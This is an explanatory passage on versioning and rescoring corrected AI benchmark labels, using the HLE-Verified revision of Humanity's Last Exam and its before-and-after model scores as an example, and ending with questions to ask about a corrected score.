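The original labels should stay available under their own version number, because published scores depend on them. The corrected version needs a log with an entry for each change. For the $387 tax refund, the entry would list the old and new answers, the line of the form that requires the change, and who approved it and when. The team should then rescore every model whose outputs it has, not only the model that exposed the error.

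*HLE-Verified* also divides the 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam into 668 that reviewers accepted unchanged, 1,143 that they revised, and 689 that remain uncertain. For each revision, two outside teams independently proposed repairs, and experts within the project chose one or combined them without changing what the question was meant to test. Each uncertain item has a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it.

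A legal or ethical benchmark would probably have a larger share of uncertain items. The project attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check one another's work. Among the suspect items in the humanities and social sciences, fewer than 30% of the stored answers passed, and reviewers marked most of the rest uncertain rather than wrong.

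The project reports scores before and after the revision, both for the full set and for the items whose question or answer changed. Four of the seven models in its results table appear here.

| Model | Full set, before | Full set, after | Changed items, before | Changed items, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
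| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |

The revision broke a tie but otherwise left the ranking of the seven models on the full set unchanged. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, produced *HLE-Verified*, but the Qwen model in the table gained about as much as its competitors. Experts screened every item, not only those that models got wrong. But models helped flag items and draft repairs, which may account for some of the gains.

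The results table gives percentages without the number of items behind them. For most models, the gain on the full set is about 26% of the gain on the changed items, so the changed items must make up roughly a quarter of the set. The paper also gives DeepSeek-V3.2's gain as 11.50 points in the table but 10.79 in the text. Raw counts would show what share of the items changed and which gain is correct.

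Reporting denominators matters most when a correction removes items. Suppose a model originally gets 400 of 500 items right, or 80.0%. The team drops 25 items, of which the model had 10 right, and its score rises to 390 out of 475, or 82.1%. Correcting labels on the remaining items then gives it a net gain of eight, bringing its score to 398 out of 475, or 83.8%. Publishing all three scores shows that more than half of the increase came from dropping items.

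### When models have to answer again

A team can rescore saved outputs after a change that leaves the models' input the same, such as a corrected label, a repaired scoring program, or a decision to accept a second answer. The team needs the complete outputs, because a file that records only "right" or "wrong" can't be rescored.

If the input changes, every model has to answer again. In Xiao and Cai's published corrections, for example, restoring missing tax rates to a question creates a new version that needs new answers. The same applies to rewording a question, adding a fact or changing a worked example. Adding "the law is unsettled" to the answer options also requires new answers, since a model that answered "yes" could not have chosen it.

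Many models answer differently each time, so when the team collects new outputs, it should also rerun some unchanged items to see how much scores vary by chance. It should use the same settings and number of attempts for every model and keep the failed attempts. If a developer has withdrawn an older model, the team can compare it with newer ones only on items whose input hasn't changed.

*HLE-Verified* averaged five answers per item, which reduces this random variation. But its table combines changed items that have new questions with those that have only new answers. A separate figure for the items with only new answers would show how much of the gain came from correcting the key.

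### Questions to ask about a corrected score

- Do the new labels answer the same question as the old ones, under the same authority?
- Did the team publish its rules before it saw any results? If not, what scores would other defensible rules have given?
- Did reviewers check a random sample of the items on which the model and the label agreed?
- Who decided the disputed items, who paid them, and could they tell which answer was the model's?
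- How many marks did the model lose, and how many did it gain?
- How many items are behind each percentage, and what happened to the ones that nobody could settle?
- Did the team rescore every model, and did they all answer again wherever a question changed?
- Can an outsider download the original labels and the log of changes, and reproduce both scores?
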